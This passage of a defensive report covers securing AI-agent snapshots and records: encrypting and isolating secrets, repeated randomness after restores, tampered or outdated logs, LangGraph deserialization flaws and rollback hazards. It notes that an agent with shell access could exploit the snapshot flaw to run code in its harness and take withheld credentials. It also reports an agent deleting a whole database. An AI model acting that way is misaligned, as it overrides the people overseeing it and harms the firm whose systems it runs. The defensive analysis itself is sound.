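Encryption protects a snapshot in storage. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Container Checkpoints* (Reber, Stoyanov and Armour, 2023) proposed building it into CRIU. The design uses asymmetric encryption, in which one key locks the data and another unlocks it. The machine that takes the snapshots needs only the locking key, so an attacker who later takes over that machine can't read earlier snapshots. But whoever restores a snapshot needs the unlocking key, and the restored copy is as readable as the original.

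Keeping the secret out of the snapshot is safer. The invoice agent's files could contain only the name of a bank credential, while a program outside the agent's machine adds the credential to each approved request. Someone who stole the snapshot would get only the name, which is useless elsewhere. However, anyone who can run the restored agent with access to the outside program can still make payments through it.

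Some programs can't avoid holding a secret in memory. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a paper about the virtual machines behind Amazon's Lambda service, proposes that programs mark the memory that contains secrets. The operating system erases the marked memory just before the snapshot, and the program fetches the secret again after a restore. If an overseer runs the restored copy in isolation, it may not be able to reach the service that supplies the secret. This is useful if the secret would give the copy access to a real bank, but not if the copy needs it to decrypt its own files.

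Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage when a secret ends up in a snapshot. If the agent's bank token lasts 15 minutes, a thief who copies the snapshot an hour later can't use it. Expiry also helps when an agent obtains a cloud credential, crashes before recording it, and requests another after the restore, a problem Wu and colleagues describe in *Safe to Resume?*. Nobody is tracking the first credential, so without expiry it would stay valid until someone found it. But expiry doesn't protect the invoices and emails in the snapshot, which are just as sensitive a year later.

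### When two copies produce the same random numbers

Programs use random numbers to create encryption keys and unique request identifiers. The numbers usually come from a generator that calculates a long sequence from an unpredictable starting value. A snapshot saves the generator's current state along with the rest of memory, so two machines restored from the same snapshot can produce the same sequence.

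Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, showed that reusing a snapshot could defeat the encryption of popular software. They opened a web browser in a virtual machine, took a snapshot and restored it twice, visiting a different secure website each time. In all three trials, on both Windows and Linux, Firefox sent the two sites the same secret value, which determines the encryption key for the visit. The operator of one site could therefore have decrypted intercepted traffic between the user and the other site. Moving the mouse far enough after the restore prevented this, because Firefox drew randomness from mouse movements. Chrome had the same flaw on Linux if it had visited a secure site before the snapshot. On Windows, Chrome, Internet Explorer and Safari did not send the same secret to different sites.

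Web servers could lose their secret keys altogether. Some of them signed messages with a method called DSA, which needs a new random number *k* for every signature. A signature consists of a number *r*, which depends on *k*, and a second number

*s* = (*h* + *x* × *r*) / *k*

Here *h* is calculated from the message, *x* is the server's secret key, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Two signatures made with the same *k* also have the same *r*, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

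*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

An attacker who has *k* can compute *x* from the first equation and impersonate the server. Ristenpart and Yilek restored an Apache web server five times in each of six setups and compared the ten pairs of runs from each setup. With VirtualBox, a program for running virtual machines, *k* repeated in all ten pairs. Apache used the time as a source of randomness, but the restored machine corrected its clock only after the server had answered requests. With VMware, a competing program, *k* repeated in zero to six of the ten pairs, depending on the setup.

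Drawing random numbers directly from the operating system did not always solve the problem. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) found cases in which Linux's own generator produced identical bits each time someone resumed the same snapshot.

Modern virtual machines can alert the operating system to a restore. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a 128-bit random identifier that changes when someone restores or clones a machine, but not when they pause or restart it. Lambda's virtual machines run on software called Firecracker. According to its documentation, *Entropy for Clones*, Linux has supported the identifier since version 5.18 and uses each new value to reset its random number generator, so that two copies get different random numbers from the operating system. A copy runs briefly before this reset, but since version 6.8 Linux has sent programs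 a signal when the reset is complete.

Programs with their own random number generators are still at risk. *#snapsafety*, a talk at the open-source software conference FOSDEM, warns that two copies of such a program may return the same sequence of numbers. AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells developers to create identifiers and secrets only after a copy has started, and provides a modified version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. VMGenID also gives no warning when someone restores a container with CRIU, because only the processes go back to an earlier state. The host's operating system, which the container uses, keeps its generator running normally, but a program's own generator returns to its old state with the rest of the program's memory.

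For agents, repeated identifiers can cause as much trouble as repeated keys. Suppose two live copies of the invoice agent pay different suppliers, and the payment program in each creates its idempotency key from a restored random number generator. The bank could receive the same key twice and treat the second payment as a repeat of the first. *ACRFence* describes the opposite mistake, in which a restored agent sends a new identifier for an old payment. An overseer who resamples in isolation doesn't risk a real payment, but if the snapshot also contains the software that runs the model, a hundred copies might choose the same tokens, and the overseer would count one sample as a hundred independent ones.

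### Altered records and altered states

Someone who can write to stored runs can deceive the people who read them or the agent that resumes from them. Suppose the invoice agent's developer edits the saved message to the manager so that it mentions the new account. An investigator will conclude that the manager approved the change, and the company may never fix the agent. The investigator can discover the edit by comparing the record with the manager's inbox, which is still useful weeks after the payment.

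If someone changes the agent's saved state from "awaiting approval" to "approved", the agent may pay as soon as it resumes, so the harness has to detect the change before loading the snapshot. The agent itself is a poor safeguard, since models in the experiments with inserted text rarely mentioned a replaced turn unless asked.

Loading an altered snapshot can do harm even before the agent resumes. The harness must convert the stored data back into program objects, and if the data can specify which functions to run during the conversion, an attacker can make the harness run their code. Researchers have reported three such flaws in LangGraph since late 2025. *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), a GitHub advisory reproduced in the public vulnerability database OSV, covers the most serious one, which affected the default way of saving snapshots in all versions of the langgraph-checkpoint package before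 3.0.0. An attacker could exploit it without access to the storage by getting crafted data into the saved state of an agent that accepted input from outsiders. Version 3.0.0 fixed the flaw by limiting the conversion to an approved list of object types.

The other two flaws require write access to the stored snapshots. OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) lists versions up to 1.0.9 as affected and states that no patch is publicly known. OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) describes a similar flaw, which the developers fixed in version 4.1.1. The entry notes that an intruder gaining write access is already a serious incident in most deployments, and that the flaw makes it worse by also letting the intruder run code in the application.

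That reasoning assumes an outside intruder, but the agent itself could be the attacker. LangGraph can store snapshots in SQLite, which normally keeps a whole database in one file. If the agent can run shell commands on the machine that holds this file, it may already have the write access that the attack requires. With that access, it could run code inside the harness, which often holds credentials that the agent is not supposed to have. The advisories don't report any case of this, but the risk is a good reason to keep the file where the agent can't write to it.

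### Detecting altered or outdated records

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from data, and almost any change to the data gives a different hash. In a hash-chained log, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *i* = H(contents of entry *i*, hash of entry *i* − 1)

H is the function that calculates the fingerprint. For the invoice run, a log with three entries might look like this, with invented four-character hashes instead of the 64 characters of a common real one:

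| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads an invoice with a new account number | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | The agent asks for approval without mentioning the account | a3f1 | 7c02 |
| 3 | The agent sends the payment | 7c02 | e95b |

Suppose someone edits entry 2 so that the request mentions the account. The hash of entry 2 changes, say to 18d4, and no longer matches the 7c02 recorded in entry 3. The forger can change entry 3 to match, but then the final hash is no longer e95b. An overseer who kept a copy of e95b elsewhere will know that the log has changed.

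Without the outside copy, a forger can recalculate the whole chain. The copy also has to be recent, because if the overseer saved only the hash of entry 2, a forger could delete entry 3 and leave a shorter chain that still matches.

A hash chain can reveal later alterations, but it can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. If the harness recorded a false version of the message, all the hashes would still match. The chain also doesn't show events the harness never logged. To check those, an investigator needs records from someone else, such as the bank's statement.

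Append-only storage prevents alterations instead of revealing them. The harness can add entries but can't change or delete old ones, so an agent that takes over the harness can write false entries from then on but can't alter the record of what it did before. This protection fails if the agent has another way into the storage, as at PocketOS, where an agent was able to delete a whole database. A storage administrator may still be able to erase entries, so a company that wants outsiders to trust its records could have another organisation hold a copy, or at least the latest hashes.

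Hashes also can't show whether a snapshot is the newest. An attacker could present an old but genuine snapshot as current, for example one from before the company withdrew the agent's permission to make payments. To detect this, the harness can keep a counter outside the snapshots, raise it by one at every save, and store its value in the snapshot. If the counter is at 57 and the supposedly latest snapshot is numbered 52, the snapshot is out of date. A legitimate rollback produces the same mismatch, so the harness also needs a protected record of who ordered each rollback. A crash between saving the snapshot and raising the counter can also put the two numbers out of step, and the rule for handling that case mustn't let an attacker go back one snapshot unnoticed.

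### When everything in the snapshot is genuine

An authorised rollback to an unaltered snapshot passes all of these checks. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues show that it can still attach a valid check, permission or approval to the wrong object. They argue that a restored run should have what they call execution continuity, which means that everything it relies on must fit together as part of one valid history. They demonstrated three violations:

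- In Hermes, a rollback brought back malicious code, but the agent still had the result of a security check that the cleaned version had passed. It released the malicious code as verified.
- In Cline, a permission that covered only a test mailbox took effect on a real one, so the service began to forward real emails.
- In LangGraph, one approval led to two payments.

In each demonstration, the attacker influenced the agent's instructions or controlled a service it used, but never touched the snapshots.

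To find out how common the underlying problems are, the researchers examined the 1,735 runs in which they had restored a random snapshot. The table gives the share of each framework's 347 runs that had each problem:

| Framework | Restored state incomplete | Restored parts inconsistent | Outside world had changed | Agent took a different path | Earlier outside effect forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
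| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

E2B avoided the first two problems because it copies the machine's files and memory together. Such snapshots are the safest to resume from, but they also contain the most secrets and so do the most damage if they leak. Hermes and Cline often restored files and conversation from different moments. The figures in the last column would probably be higher for agents that send payments or messages, since few of the test tasks changed anything outside the machine. Wu and colleagues caution against ranking the frameworks by these figures, partly because the frameworks take snapshots at different times.

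The percentages cover hazards, many of which might never hurt anyone. The researchers counted a mismatch if it could make the task fail or change its result. To test whether attackers could exploit such mismatches, they picked 30 and built an attack for each, assuming the agent had loaded a malicious set of instructions. All 30 attacks worked. But an attacker who writes an agent's instructions can do harm in many other ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much rollback adds to the danger.

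Wu and colleagues suggest several defences but haven't tested them. One is to save concrete facts instead of words whose meaning depends on the moment. They found 1,357 such expressions in the runs, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If the invoice agent's notes say "the manager has approved the current invoice", a restored agent may apply the approval to whichever invoice is open. A note with the invoice number, amount, account and date is much harder to misapply. Another is to save the remaining steps and success conditions in more detail, which leaves the resumed agent less room to take a different path.

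To handle outside effects, the researchers recommend transactions, idempotency keys and lasting records of what the agent has done. Changing the order in which the harness acts and saves is not enough. In 96 simulated workflows, the researchers caused a crash between these two steps. When the harness acted first and then saved that the action was complete, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93 because the agent skipped an action that had never happened.

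A harness could also treat every check and approval as expired after a rollback unless it is tied to the exact object it covered. In the Hermes case, the result of the security check could include a hash of the cleaned code. The restored code would have a different hash, so the agent would have to run the check again. For the invoice agent, this rule might mean asking the manager once more after each rollback, which is reasonable if it avoids a wrong payment.

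### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

Keeping complete records for longer gives thieves more time to steal customers' data, but it also helps investigators. Anthropic found its fourth incident in old transcripts that its first search had missed.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require both the company that provides such a system and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

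An agent that only pays invoices is probably not a high-risk system. Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires only a log of events, which contains much less information than a snapshot. A company could therefore comply and still lack what it needs to resample a run.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by contrast requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary and gives people a right to have it erased, with exceptions such as data that a company has a legal duty to keep. The AI Act requires only six months of retention, so a company that wants to keep full snapshots for longer has to justify it.

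Snapshots make it difficult to erase data. One customer's details may be in dozens of them, and cutting the details out of a memory image may make it impossible to restore. Restoring a snapshot can also bring erased data back. If a customer has their details removed on Tuesday and someone restores Monday's snapshot on Wednesday, the agent has the details again. To prevent this, the harness can keep a list of erased records outside the snapshots and delete those records again after every restore. The list should identify the records without repeating their contents.

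Ding and colleagues argue that deleting a record should also delete everything an agent has derived from it, such as summaries. They surveyed the field and found more research on how agents collect and retrieve information than on how to govern, recover or give it up, and they call rollback the rarest capability. Researchers have therefore probably paid little attention to how a restore should treat information that someone has since deleted or withdrawn.

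Hash-chained logs have a similar problem, since erasing a name from an old entry breaks the chain. A company can instead store personal data separately and put only a hash of it in the log, so that it can later delete the data without breaking the chain. A hash alone may not protect a value that is easy to guess. There are only about 36,500 dates in a century, for example, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the one that matches a birth date. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing it prevents this, provided the company deletes the number along with the data.

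Encryption can make it easier to delete a run that has many copies. If the company encrypts each run with a separate key, destroying a run's key makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups. No one can resample the run after that.

Different parts of a run can have different retention periods. A company might keep memory images for a few weeks, conversations for a few months and the event log for longer. It might also suspend deletion for any run under investigation. Memory images are the most sensitive and take up the most space, and investigators can often do without them. Most of Anthropic's resampling needed only transcripts and simulated tool results.
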